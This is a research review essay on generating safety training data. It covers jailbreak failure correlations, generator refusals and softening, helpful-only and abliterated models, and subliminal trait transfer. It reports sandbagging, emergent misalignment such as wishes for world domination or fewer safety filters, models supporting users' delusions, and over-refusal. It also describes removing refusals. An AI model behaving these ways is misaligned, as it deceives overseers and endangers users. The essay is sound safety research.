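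Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. The WildGuard classifier labelled each answer as a refusal or not, which gave each model a failure rate on every prompt. The researchers correlated these failure rates across prompts for each pair of models. A high correlation means that both models tend to fail on the same prompts.

Because 20 answers give only a rough estimate of a failure rate, even two identical models would not correlate perfectly. To correct for this, the researchers measured the reliability of each model's estimates by how closely its odd-numbered answers matched its even-numbered ones. They then divided the raw correlation between two models by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. In one set of 12 models, the average raw correlation between twins was 0.930 and the reliabilities were about 0.945, giving a corrected correlation of 0.984. The correction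 appears to work well, because when the researchers repeated the safety training on the same base models with the examples in the same order, the corrected correlation was 0.9999.

| Measurement | Same pretraining run | Same data, different run | Different data and run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected correlation of failure rates | 0.984 | 0.811 | 0.779 |
| Chance that a prompt that breaks one model at least 90% of the time does the same to the other | 75.0% | 60.9% | 58.7% |
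| Failure rate of the second model on the first model's worst tenth of prompts, relative to the first model's own rate | 99.4% | 93.1% | 91.9% |

Using a different pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and also changing the data lowered it by only another 0.032. The order was the same for all 25 data recipes. Every pair of twins had a correlation of 0.966 or higher, while no pair from different runs on the same data exceeded 0.857.

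Data could still make a large difference in unusual cases. One recipe kept only the top 3% of documents according to a quality classifier, and its models had an average correlation of 0.647 with models from other recipes. The average effect of data may therefore have been small partly because most of the 25 recipes were similar.

### Does the result survive other choices?

The safety data doesn't seem to be responsible for the gap between twins and pairs from different runs. When Chang and colleagues retrained models from one data recipe with a different collection of public safety data, the gap was 0.178, compared with 0.175 before. The gap also appeared in smaller models, at 0.204 for 150 million weights and 0.211 for 300 million, against 0.171 for the comparable models with 1 billion. There is no clear trend to extend to bigger models, because with a different classifier, the gap was larger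 in the largest models than in the smallest.

WildGuard often labelled refusals as compliance. Its labels gave an average failure rate of 53%, which human checks lowered to about 28%. Twins give nearly identical answers, so WildGuard could make the same mistake on both and exaggerate their similarity. Two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models without knowing which model had written them or how WildGuard had labelled them. The gap was 0.156 with their labels and 0.203 with WildGuard's on the same answers, both without the noise correction. The human result supports a real difference, but its 95% interval of 0.036 to 0.294 leaves the size uncertain.

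The researchers also pretrained one of the models twice more from its original seed. These runs used the same starting weights and the same data in the same order, but graphics processors don't carry out every calculation identically, and tiny differences grow during training. By the end, the new weights were about 94% as far from the original ones as the weights of a run with a different seed. After safety training, models from the three runs correlated with each other at 0.844 on average, much closer to the 0.814 for different seeds than to the 0.985 for twins from the same recipe.

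Twins therefore start from the same set of trained weights, which a developer can't recreate by repeating the training procedure. A helpful-only model made from the trained model's own base model would share that starting point, but a generator from a new pretraining run would not, even if the same developer trained it on the same text. Whether two models come from the same pretraining run is probably a better guide to how alike their weaknesses are than whether they come from the same company.

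### Hard prompts and individual weaknesses

A correlation of 0.779 between models with different data and different runs is still very high. Some of that correlation comes from jailbreaks that usually work on every model or rarely work on any. Of the 3,212 jailbreaks, 151 broke all 12 models from one recipe at least 90% of the time, and 215 broke none of them more than 10% of the time.

Chang and colleagues were able to remove much of this common difficulty for one group of prompts. Each prompt placed one of 300 harmful requests inside one of 91 *attack templates*, reusable wrappers that fit around any request. They estimated how strong each template was and how hard each request was to refuse, then subtracted both effects to leave the failure rate specific to each combination of template and request. On this remainder, models from different data recipes correlated at 0.37 and models from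 different runs on the same data at 0.42, while twins still correlated at just under 0.95.

Much of the overlap between unrelated models is therefore general difficulty, but the extra overlap between twins is large on these prompts.

The same contrast appears in which attack works best. The template that worked best on one model also worked best on its twin in 67% of pairs, but in only 27% of pairs when the second model came from a different run on the same data. Each template had between 5 and 24 prompts, so some of these changes are noise. But noise affects twins too, so it can't easily explain why the figure is so much lower for different runs. When one template beat another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed on its twin 2.2% of the time and on a model from a different run 25.3% of the time.

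Even so, runs differ mostly in degree. Only about 0.2% of prompts made one model fail at least 90% of the time but made a model from another run on the same data fail at most 10% of the time. When the data also differed, the figure was about 0.4%, or roughly 12 of 3,211 prompts.

Data seems to matter more for how often a model fails than for which prompts make it fail. The data recipe accounted for about 49% of the variation in average failure rates between models, the pretraining run for 32%, and the order of the safety training examples for the remaining 19%. This ranking is uncertain, because replacing WildGuard with a second classifier lowered the recipe's share to 23% and raised the run's share to 49%. If the original result is right, better pretraining data could make a model safer on average but leave it with much the same relative weak points as other models.

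### From resisting prompts to writing them

The 0.984 figure can't be used in the earlier example with 1,000 kinds of harm, because Chang and colleagues measured two models' failures to refuse the same prompts, and none of their models had to think of a harmful request.

Their experiments on the models' internal activity suggest that the difference between refusing and writing matters. The difference between a model's average activity on harmful and harmless instructions gives a *refusal direction*, a pattern of activity linked to refusing. On each jailbreak, they changed one model's activity along this direction to match the level in a model from another pretraining run. Matching this single number per prompt moved the similarity of the two models' failure rates about halfway to that of twins. When the researchers assigned the numbers to the wrong prompts, the models became less alike.

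The test covered only one data recipe and one layer of small models, but it suggests that the twins are alike largely in how strongly a given prompt triggers refusal. A generator with the same weakness could still write prompts that exploit it, as Gopher did. A closely related model could even be better at this, because the prompts that break one twin break the other almost as often.

The twins' later training differed only in the order of the examples, so they were also more alike than a helpful-only generator and a safety-trained model from the same base model would be. Chang and colleagues didn't compare models with the same base but different safety data, so it's unknown how much the 0.984 would drop if the safety data differed.

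The study may also overstate how alike unrelated models are. All 150 models shared an architecture and nearly all of their later training, which models from rival companies would not. The researchers also compared them with OLMo 2 1B, a released model that the research institute Ai2 had pretrained separately and then trained further with the same recipe as the 150. The 150 models correlated with it at 0.636 on average, well below the 0.779 between models from different data recipes.

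The other major gap in the evidence is model size. The largest models in the study had 1 billion weights, because the design needs several complete pretraining runs on the same data. Chang and colleagues cite an earlier project where each run of a 7-billion-weight model took about 15,000 hours of processor time. Larger models with more thorough safety training might have fewer weaknesses specific to one run, or they might resist the common jailbreaks so well that most of their remaining weaknesses are specific to one run.

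## What does a safety-trained generator leave out?

Suppose a developer wants training data about stalking and asks a generator for a message from someone trying to find out where a former partner lives. A safety-trained generator may refuse. It may write the message but add a warning that stalking is a crime, which a real stalker would leave out. It may write something milder, such as a question about tracing an old school friend. Or it may switch to a safer topic, with a message from someone who wants to keep their own address private.

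If the generator sanitizes a harmful request by writing a milder one or changing the topic, the trained model practises on a question it should simply answer. If that question is still labelled harmful, training could even teach the model to refuse ordinary questions, such as ones about old friends. Either way, the model gets no practice with the original request.

If the pipeline stores whatever text the generator returns, an open refusal, such as an apology for not being able to help, also ends up in the data as a "harmful request". A safety classifier trained on enough of these would start to flag apologies. *SynthDetoxM* (2025), a dataset for teaching models to rewrite toxic text politely, needed a separate classifier to remove refusals.

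Simple keyword filters catch standard apologies but miss subtler refusals. *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used eight models to write hate speech for training detectors. It added a second filter for disclaimers, remarks about being a language model, and answers that discussed hate speech in the abstract. This filter caught another 8.6% of outputs, with rates from 0.1% for a Gemini model to 14.0% for a Claude model. Neither filter checks for a softened request or a change of topic.

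### Why the loss isn't random

A safety-trained generator refuses more often as requests get worse, so a developer can't make up the loss just by asking for more prompts, as they could if refusals were random. Suppose a developer asks for 10,000 prompts at each of three severities, and the generator refuses 10%, 50% and 95% of them. The developer gets 9,000 prompts at the lowest severity, 5,000 at the middle one and 500 at the highest.

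| Severity | Prompts requested | Refusal rate | Prompts left | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 10,000 | 10% | 9,000 | 62.1% |
| Moderate | 10,000 | 50% | 5,000 | 34.5% |
| Severe | 10,000 | 95% | 500 | 3.4% |

The share of severe prompts falls from a third to about 3%. If the same number of prompts had been lost at random, about 4,800 would have remained at each severity, nearly ten times the number of severe prompts that actually remained.

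The developer could ask for 200,000 severe prompts and expect to get 10,000, but the 5% that get through are probably the mildest by the generator's standards, so asking for more would mostly add to the mild end of the severe category. Softening can reduce the severe share further. If half of the 500 surviving prompts are really moderate, the true severe share is 1.7%, but a count by label would still show 500 severe prompts.

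Whether a model refuses also depends on whom the request targets. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) filled 800 templates for hateful requests with 41 demographic groups, so that requests from the same template differed only in their target. They gave the resulting 32,800 requests to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama-3.1-70B. All three models refused requests targeting Jews or Muslims most often and those targeting Taoists least often. They also refused requests about Mexicans much more often than those about Americans, Canadians or French people. There were exceptions; for example, GPT-4o showed no statistically significant difference by gender.

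These refusals are sensible enough in a chatbot, but a developer who used these models as generators would get the fewest examples of attacks on some of the groups that people attack most. The models may be refusing partly because a group is mentioned. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) asked nine models to clean up hateful messages, a harmless task, and they refused between 2.7% and 32.5% of the time, depending on the model and the dataset. They refused most often on the dataset with the most names of social groups.

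Losing the severe requests may do little damage when the trained model already refuses well and only needs its remaining gaps filled. A generator refuses what it recognises as harmful, and a related model probably recognises the same things, so the generator would mostly miss harms that the trained model already handles. This reasoning is much weaker for a model that has had no safety training, since the data is supposed to teach it to refuse. A model may also refuse a severe request in plain words but comply with a jailbroken version, and a developer needs the severe request to build that version.

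### How much do generators refuse and soften?

Sanitization affects answers as well as prompts, which matters because a training pair needs a harmful answer to contrast with the good one. *From Threat to Tool* (Chae, Jin and Kim, 2025) measured how often three open models gave harmful answers to the requests in four safety benchmarks. Averaged over the benchmarks and four automated graders, the rates were 2.15% for Llama-3.1-8B, 4.69% for Qwen2.5-7B and 26.76% for Mistral-7B.

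At Llama's rate, 2,000 harmful prompts would yield about 43 bad answers, compared with about 535 at Mistral's. Mistral's figure is less certain, because on one benchmark the graders' estimates ranged from 21% to 49%. Llama's rate was low with every grader, and on the same benchmark no grader found any harmful answers from Llama.

*PersonaHate* gives the most detailed measurements for prompts and other harmful text. Zhang and colleagues gave eight generators the same 155,380 instructions, each to write a short fictional monologue in which a character expresses positive or negative views about one of 34 social groups. Six automated judges labelled the results, and a text counted as hateful if at least four gave it that label. The table shows five of the generators, and its last column is calculated from the published rates.

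| Generator | Instructions followed | Hateful share of the output | Hateful texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.2% | 18.7% | about 28,800 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 67.1% | 17.5% | about 18,200 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.5% | 3.6% | about 3,900 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.1% | 3.9% | about 1,200 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12.3% | 4.3% | about 800 |

Llama wrote about 35 times as many hateful texts as Claude did from the same instructions. The three commercial models received three eighths of the instructions but wrote only about 5% of the hateful texts.

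GPT-4o-mini is the most informative case because it followed about as many instructions as Qwen but produced far less hate. It seems to have softened many of the texts it agreed to write. Half of the instructions asked for positive views, so it may also have refused mainly the negative ones, but refusals can't explain the whole difference. Even if it followed all 77,690 positive instructions, it must also have followed about 31,900 negative ones, and at most 12% of those texts were hateful. For Llama, which followed nearly all instructions, the share was about 37%, assuming all its hateful texts came from negative instructions.

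A negative view doesn't have to be hateful, so some of these mild texts did what the instruction asked. The labels seem good enough for a difference this large, since they matched the majority of human annotators on 87% of a sample of 400. But the generators are small or old by current standards, so the exact rates may not apply to today's models.

### Blunt, repetitive and out of character

Even when a model writes harmful text, the result may be a poor imitation of what people write. *ToxiLab* (Hui, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested open models as generators of data for detecting toxic content. Google's Gemma refused, and the other models often wrote repetitive text or harmful statements so blunt that they would be easy to detect. Better prompts helped only a little. *ToxiGAN* (2026) also reports that GPT-4 and Llama 3 tended to avoid writing explicitly toxic text, or failed to write it,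 even with careful prompting.

Hui and colleagues then trained Mistral, one of their two best generators, on harmful text that people had labelled. They tested the result by training a small classifier on the generated data and measuring its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many harmful texts the classifier catches with how often its warnings are correct. After Mistral had trained on a mixture of hateful, violent and sexual text, the score for sexual content rose from 0.534 to 0.835, and the score for hate from 0.608 to 0.672. The mixture contained no self-harm data, and the score for self-harm fell from 0.560 to 0.541. This is only one category, but it is consistent with the worry that this kind of training mainly improves the harms it covers. Such training also requires the developer to already have real harmful text.

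Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, studied how models soften fictional characters. They asked leading models to play 800 characters, split evenly between moral paragons, flawed but good people, egoists and villains. An automated grader started from 5 points and deducted some whenever a model acted out of character. The average score was 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop came between the flawed but good characters and the egoists, who are selfish but not malicious.

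The models Yi and colleagues tested had particular trouble portraying deceitful and manipulative villains, and often replaced subtle malice with open aggression. A generator with this habit might turn a patient, friendly scammer into a rude one, and a model trained on its output would get no practice with the friendly kind. This is indirect evidence about the effect of safety training, because the study didn't compare each model with a version that lacked it, and villains may simply be harder to write.

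### When generators comply

Safety-trained models sometimes write harmful requests when asked. In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 for 6,000 requests that violate safety policies, on subjects such as weapons, fraud and hacking, and told it that the requests would be used to train and test refusals. About 5,000 harmful requests went into the final training set. In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026), GPT-4 and Gemini also wrote requests that should trigger refusals, without adding disclaimers or moralising.

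So refusal depends on the model and on what the developer says the text is for. The form of the request probably matters too. Chen and colleagues asked for prompts of one or two sentences, without solutions, and a short question about a crime is much less dangerous than instructions for committing it. They don't report how often GPT-5 refused, so their success in generating prompts doesn't rule out that it softened some of them. Their instructions also excluded any sexual content involving minors, so the data has no examples of one of the most serious harms, regardless of what GPT-5 would have written.

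Ordinary fine-tuning on the data cut the attack success rate for a 7-billion-weight reasoning model from 66.0% to 11.2% on a benchmark of policy-violating requests, but only from 64.4% to 53.6% on a set of jailbreaks. The generated requests may have been too simple to prepare the model for jailbreaks, but they can't have been the only limit. The researchers' full method adds a training signal from a classifier that had also learned from GPT-5's data, and it cut the jailbreak figure to 18.8%.

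A generator can also be too compliant. In *AEGIS2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) built a dataset at NVIDIA for training safety classifiers. The prompts came from existing collections, and an older model, Mistral-7B, wrote the answers. It complied with so many harmful requests that the dataset had too few refusals. A classifier needs examples of refusals to learn that refusing a harmful request is safe. The team had a second model, Gemma-2-27B, write 5,200 refusals, which made up 30% of the dataset's 17,368 prompt-answer pairs. Adding these refusals improved the classifier.

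Using one model to write most of the harmful answers and another to write most of the refusals carries its own risk, because a classifier might partly learn to tell the two writing styles apart. It would then do well on test data from the same models and worse on real conversations.

### Ways around the refusal

Developers who can't get harmful text from a safety-trained model can override its refusals, switch to a model with little or no refusal training, or start from harmful text that people have already written. Models with little or no refusal training include helpful-only models and the pretrained model that wrote most of the red-team prompts for *Constitutional AI*.

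Outside the large AI companies, researchers often use "uncensored" models, which are open models retrained to comply with every request. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) at Apple generated a million user queries to train a small safety classifier. Uncensored models wrote the 500,000 unsafe queries, and ordinary safety-trained models wrote the 500,000 safe ones. This split carries the same risk of teaching the classifier to recognize writing style rather than harmful content.

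More generated data didn't always help. On ToxicChat, a benchmark built from conversations with real users, the classifier's F1 score was 0.49 without generated data, 0.59 with 100,000 generated queries and 0.55 with the full million. When the team kept only generated queries that resembled real ones, the score rose to 0.77. Part of that gain may come from tailoring the data to the benchmark, because the real queries used for comparison also came from ToxicChat. Still, the gain suggests that many of the generated queries were unlike what users write, even though refusals were no longer the obstacle.

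In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) started from harmful web pages instead of asking a model to invent harm. They scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). A model rewrote the moderately harmful text to explain its context and risks, and turned the worst text into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. They also produced educational material on why such requests are wrong. They then pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on different data mixtures, gave them safety training, and fine-tuned them on harmless maths problems, a step that tends to weaken safety training.

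| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same plus refusals based on the worst text | 25.1% |
| The same plus moral education | 20.0% |

The model trained only on the safest text was easier to attack than the one trained on everything. Maini and colleagues think this is because it hadn't learned how to respond to unsafe material. This result is probably the closest available evidence that leaving out severe content makes a model less safe. But it comes from pretraining, where filtering removes much more than harmful requests, and the difference of five percentage points is modest.

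An approach that starts from real text might cover some harms that a model would never generate on its own, because the text supplies the harm. But a model still rewrites the text and can soften a request in the process. The approach will also miss harms that nobody has written about online.

Overriding refusals doesn't guarantee varied text either. In *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) switched off refusals in several open models and had them write toxic versions of neutral sentences. They then used the pairs to train other models to remove toxicity. Those models scored between 0.428 and 0.459 on a combined measure of politeness, fluency and preserved meaning, compared with 0.481 for a model trained on human-written toxic sentences.

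Pletenev and colleagues blame the generators' narrow vocabulary. The human sentences contained 390 different insults and the generated ones between 293 and 367. One Qwen model used its most common swear word 15,413 times, while the most common one in the human data appeared 6,080 times. Refusals can't explain this repetition, because the researchers had already switched them off. Vocabulary is probably only part of the explanation, since another generated dataset had 386 different insults and still led to a score of just 0.338. That generator started from negative film reviews, and adding insults to them often changed their meaning.

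## Do helpful-only generators remove the problem?

A developer whose generator refuses to write harmful requests can switch to a helpful-only version of the same model. The developer can make one by stopping before refusal training, or by fine-tuning a safety-trained model on examples of compliance until it no longer refuses. A third method, *abliteration*, removes the refusal direction, the pattern of internal activity linked to refusing.

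According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI built a helpful-only GPT-4o by removing safety-related requests and refusals from the model's later training data, then rewarding the model for answering every query.

Large AI companies mostly keep helpful-only models to themselves and use them to measure abilities that a safety-trained model would refuse to show. For example, Anthropic tested whether a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 could run an influence campaign on its own, and found that it fell well short. Outsiders get access only if the developer agrees. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that OpenAI let the UK's AI Security Institute use helpful-only variants when it tested the biosecurity safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. But Anthropic left the institute out of pre-release testing of Claude Mythos 5.1, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest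 Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

Everyone else has to modify an open model or find one already modified. Zhao and Dong (2025) released *Jinx*, a set of helpful-only versions of ten open models from the DeepSeek, Qwen and gpt-oss series, and suggested using them to write data for safety classifiers. The original Qwen3-32B refused 89% of the harmful requests in a standard test, and the Jinx version refused none.

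### What survives when the refusals go

A refusal rate near zero on one test doesn't show how thoroughly a model has changed. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (2026), a study from the MATS and Anthropic Fellows research programmes, tested five helpful-only models more broadly. They were versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the Jinx version of Qwen3-32B, and an abliterated Qwen3.5 with 35 billion weights.

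| Fault | Helpful-only models that showed it |
|---|---|
| Still refused some harmful requests | Sonnet 4.5, and Opus 4.5 to a lesser extent |
| Expressed regret after complying | Jinx, Sonnet 4.5 |
| Behaved badly outside harmful requests | Jinx, abliterated Qwen3.5, and Sonnet 4 more rarely |
| Supported users' delusions | Jinx, abliterated Qwen3.5, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.5 |
| Kept helping with harm when told to refuse | Most of the five |
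| Gave strongly pro-government answers about China | Jinx, abliterated Qwen3.5 |

The study was about the models themselves, not about data they write, so the consequences for safety data are a matter of inference.

Leftover refusals are the easiest fault to handle because a developer can see them. Sharma and colleagues had to filter refusals out of a helpful-only generator's output. But if the refusals cluster on a few kinds of harm, the data will contain few examples of those harms, as it would with a safety-trained generator.

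Stopping a model's training before it learns to refuse doesn't guarantee that it will comply with harmful requests. Researchers taught open base models to follow instructions using only harmless maths problems, and some of the models still often refused harmful requests. One possible reason is that recent pretraining text contains a lot of chatbot output, including refusals.

The regret appeared when a user questioned the model about a harmful answer it had just given. Jinx and Sonnet 4.5 often said the answer had been inappropriate. A generator that writes single requests may never show this regret, but it could affect longer conversations. If a developer wants ten messages in which a stalker keeps pressing for an address, a generator that still disapproves of harmful requests might have the stalker apologise by the sixth. The conversation would then not train the model to handle users who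 persist.

Training a model to comply with harmful requests can also make it respond badly to harmless ones, an example of *emergent misalignment*. Jinx sometimes answered ordinary questions by recommending dangerous or criminal acts, and it expressed a wish for world domination. Sonnet 4 lapsed less often, mostly by expressing a wish for fewer safety filters so that it could help users better. OpenAI's helpful-only GPT-4o had a milder version of the problem. It scored 7% on a misalignment test because of failures in a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user.

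This matters mainly when the generator writes the good answers as well as the harmful requests. Helpful-only models write the good answers in *Constitutional AI* and in OpenAI's deliberative alignment, and both methods depend on the model refusing when its instructions call for it. Most of the models in the study kept helping with harmful requests even when a system prompt (standing instructions placed before a conversation) told them to refuse, although they could obey other system prompts. Anthropic and OpenAI got their methods to work, so their models may have been easier to steer, or filtering may have removed the failures. A developer who downloads a helpful-only model can't assume that it will be easy to steer or that filtering will remove its failures.

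Answers to vulnerable users are another weakness. A good answer to someone who believes their neighbours are broadcasting their thoughts has to disagree gently, but most of the models tended to agree. Helpful-only models were also colder. When a user mentioned a bereavement and then asked about something unrelated, safety-trained models almost always offered sympathy, while many helpful-only models just answered the question. A system prompt asking for compassion restored some of the warmth.

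The researchers also gave models simple arithmetic problems along with information suggesting that a high score would get in the way of a goal they had been assigned. The helpful-only Opus 4.5 deliberately did badly much more often than the original model. But the original often recognised the set-up as a test and rejected it, which may explain some of the difference. Data generation would suffer if a model did poor work whenever it inferred that good data would frustrate its goal, but results on arithmetic problems can't show whether that happens.

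### Teaching the model to be helpful-only

The researchers didn't know how most of these models had been made, so they trained their own by fine-tuning Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models on examples of compliance with harmful requests, mixed with maths problems to preserve general ability. These models developed many of the same faults, and their misalignment generally grew with further training. When the researchers replaced the compliance examples with the same amount of harmless data, the models kept refusing and showed no serious misalignment. The compliance examples therefore seem to be the cause, not fine-tuning in general. Misalignment also varied with the source of those examples.

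The proposed remedy is *character training*. The researchers wrote a constitution for a helpful-only assistant, explaining how the assistant behaves and why. They trained the models on questions about the constitution and used a grader to reward answers consistent with it, rather than rewarding only compliance. In a fuller version, they also trained the models on synthetic documents based on the constitution.

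Character training reduced misalignment and regret while keeping compliance with harmful requests high. The models also became better at refusing when a system prompt told them to, and the Qwen models gave fewer censored answers. To check whether the misalignment was just hidden, the researchers had the models answer harmful requests and then asked them about seeking power. The models trained on synthetic documents became slightly more misaligned, but were still much less misaligned than the other helpful-only models.

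The models still had other faults. They often supported users' delusions and, when asked about their training, often described themselves as safety-trained. They also showed more misalignment, among other problems, when they answered without reasoning first. Training on the synthetic documents also made models more likely to do badly on purpose in the arithmetic test, sometimes because of a goal that nobody had given them.

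A developer who needs a helpful-only generator should probably prefer one with character training. However, the researchers had to specify particular behaviours, such as answering questions about China objectively, because these did not follow from a general instruction to be helpful. Someone had to know about the censorship to train it away. Developers can't write a constitution to address a gap that nobody has noticed, so character training is unlikely to fix the gaps that matter most for a shared blind spot.

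### Willing, but no better informed

The censorship result also shows that a model can stop refusing questions and still give slanted answers. Qwen's developers train their models not to answer questions on topics that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. Abliteration stopped Qwen3.5 from refusing those questions, but its answers often played down human rights concerns and left out views critical of China, especially when the questions were in Chinese.

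If this model were used to write requests for help tracking down political dissidents, it might comply every time but present the task as routine police work. Another Qwen model trained on the data may have the same slant and fail to recognize such a request as harmful. The slant could come from Qwen's later training instead of its pretraining, so this isn't a clean example of a gap inherited from shared pretraining. It does show that a model can comply with requests to write about a topic without being able to write about it well.

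Helpful-only training removes a generator's tendency to refuse harmful requests. But if the generator and the trained model come from the same base model, they still share the gaps left by its pretraining. For example, the helpful-only model has no more information about a payment app released last month than the safety-trained model does. It may also be no more likely to generate an example of an unusual fraud.

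This conclusion is an inference from how the models are made. There seems to be no published comparison of the harms generated by a helpful-only model and its safety-trained counterpart. Zhao and Dong's results offer some indirect support, because removing refusals didn't make their models more capable. Qwen3-32B's score fell from 66.9% to 62.6% on graduate-level science questions and from 87.1% to 80.1% in maths. The smaller Qwen3-8B lost almost 12 points in maths. These tests are weak evidence about knowledge of harms, but the results give no sign that removing refusals teaches a model anything new.

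Gopher's mild questions and the repetitive insults from Pletenev and colleagues' models point the same way, since refusals can't explain either.

A helpful-only generator could have fewer blind spots than the ordinary version of the same model, or more. Refusal training might discourage a model from considering some subjects, in which case a helpful-only version would think of more ideas as well as refuse less often. But safety training also exposes a model to thousands of harmful requests and the policies they violate. OpenAI removed such requests from the data for its helpful-only GPT-4o, so that model may have learned about fewer kinds of harm than the ordinary version.

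In the earlier example with 1,000 kinds of harm and a correlation of 0.8, the data had no examples for 82 of the 100 kinds that the trained model mishandled. Suppose the generator had refused to write examples for 50 of those kinds and failed to come up with the other 32. A helpful-only version could supply examples for up to 50 kinds, but the other 32 would still be missing.

To measure how much refusals and shared blind spots each contribute to gaps in the data, a researcher could ask both the helpful-only and the refusal-trained versions of a model to write harmful requests. The researcher would then sort the requests by kind of harm and compare them with a list of harms from another source, such as reports from real users. Kinds that only the helpful-only version produced would show what refusals had kept out of the data. Kinds on the outside list that neither version produced would be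 candidates for a shared blind spot.

### Owls in the numbers

A generator built from the trained model's own base may have another drawback, because it could pass its traits to the trained model through text that seems unrelated to them. Alex Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. They call the generator the *teacher* and the model that learns from its output the *student*.

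*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. A system prompt tells a teacher model that it loves owls. The researchers ask the teacher to continue short sequences of numbers and discard any answer that contains anything else or is in the wrong format. They then train a student with the same base model on the remaining answers, without the system prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the owl.

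Cloud and colleagues' mathematical explanation assumes that the teacher and student start from the same weights. A model's weights affect everything it writes, including a list of numbers. If the teacher's weights have shifted slightly, training the student to reproduce the teacher's output tends to move the student's weights in a similar direction, so the student can acquire the trait. The same training would have a different effect on a student that started from other weights. Consistent with this, the owl preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

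A teacher can pass on more serious traits than a favourite animal. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a teacher steered to cheat at computer chess generated number sequences for students with the same base model. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers that hadn't been steered to cheat. These students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which carry more information than finished text. But text alone was enough to pass on the skill of counting letters. Students improved at this from 27.3% to 59.8% after training on a teacher's answers to unrelated instructions, because the researchers had trained that teacher to count letters.

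### How fragile is the effect?

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argued that the effect depends on *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), a shortcut that trains a small add-on to a model's weights instead of all of them. The *rank* setting controls the add-on's size. The effect was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One group of students named the wolf in about 50% of answers under the system prompt used in training, but in 13% with no system prompt.

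Feng and colleagues traced part of this result to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights. Nief and colleagues had used the same rate for every rank. When Feng and colleagues tuned it separately for each rank, students with the smallest add-ons picked up the trait most strongly. With about 26,000 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, students with the smallest add-on named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for students whose weights were all trained. With 500,000 sequences, however, the effect was also strong when all the weights were trained. So a developer can't rule out the effect just by training every weight, particularly with large datasets. Safety data can reach that scale, as Apple's million generated queries did, although most safety datasets are smaller.

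It is also less clear than it first appeared that the models must share a base. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, searched more widely, using many training settings and small models whose pretraining differed in known ways, mostly Pythia models with 160 million weights. They counted how many students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did, then measured how much the preference had risen in those students.

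| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same pretrained model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer between different models occurred but was usually weak. The same pattern held in OLMo models with 1 billion weights, although an identical model had a smaller advantage there (9.6 points, compared with 2.5 for models with different starting weights and pretraining text). This fits the twin study of jailbreaks, where models from one pretraining run also had more in common than models that shared only their data.

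The advantage of sharing a base model with the teacher depends on how the student learns. Tang and colleagues also had students write their own text, then trained them to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. The students still picked up the teacher's traits, but teachers from the same base had no consistent advantage. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), misalignment also passed to students when the teacher only scored text the students had written.

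### Can unwillingness to refuse be passed on?

*Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (König, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a developer's situation. The researchers suppressed the refusal direction in Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B by different amounts, which made the models partly or almost fully helpful-only. The altered models then answered up to 1,000 harmless requests, and students with the same base model trained on the answers. Control students trained on the unaltered models' answers to the same requests. The researchers tested every student on 100 harmful requests.

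| Model | Attack success on the altered teacher | On its student | On the control student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, strongest suppression | 92% | 60% | 6% |
| Llama-2-7B, strongest suppression | 97% | 33% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, moderate suppression | 59% | 25% | 6% |
| Llama-2-7B, moderate suppression | 45% | 5% | 2% |

The students became much more likely to help with harm even though none of the requests in their training data were harmful. The Qwen student's increase in unsafe answers was about 61% of its teacher's. Llama changed little until the suppression was strong. At the strongest setting, 19% of the teacher's answers to harmful requests were garbled, which makes that result less reliable.

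"Subliminal" may not be quite the right word, because a model with its refusals suppressed might also give fewer warnings when it answers ordinary questions, and the student could be copying that visible habit. König and colleagues also didn't test whether disturbing the teacher in a random direction would have a similar effect. The result would be unwelcome to a developer whichever explanation is right.

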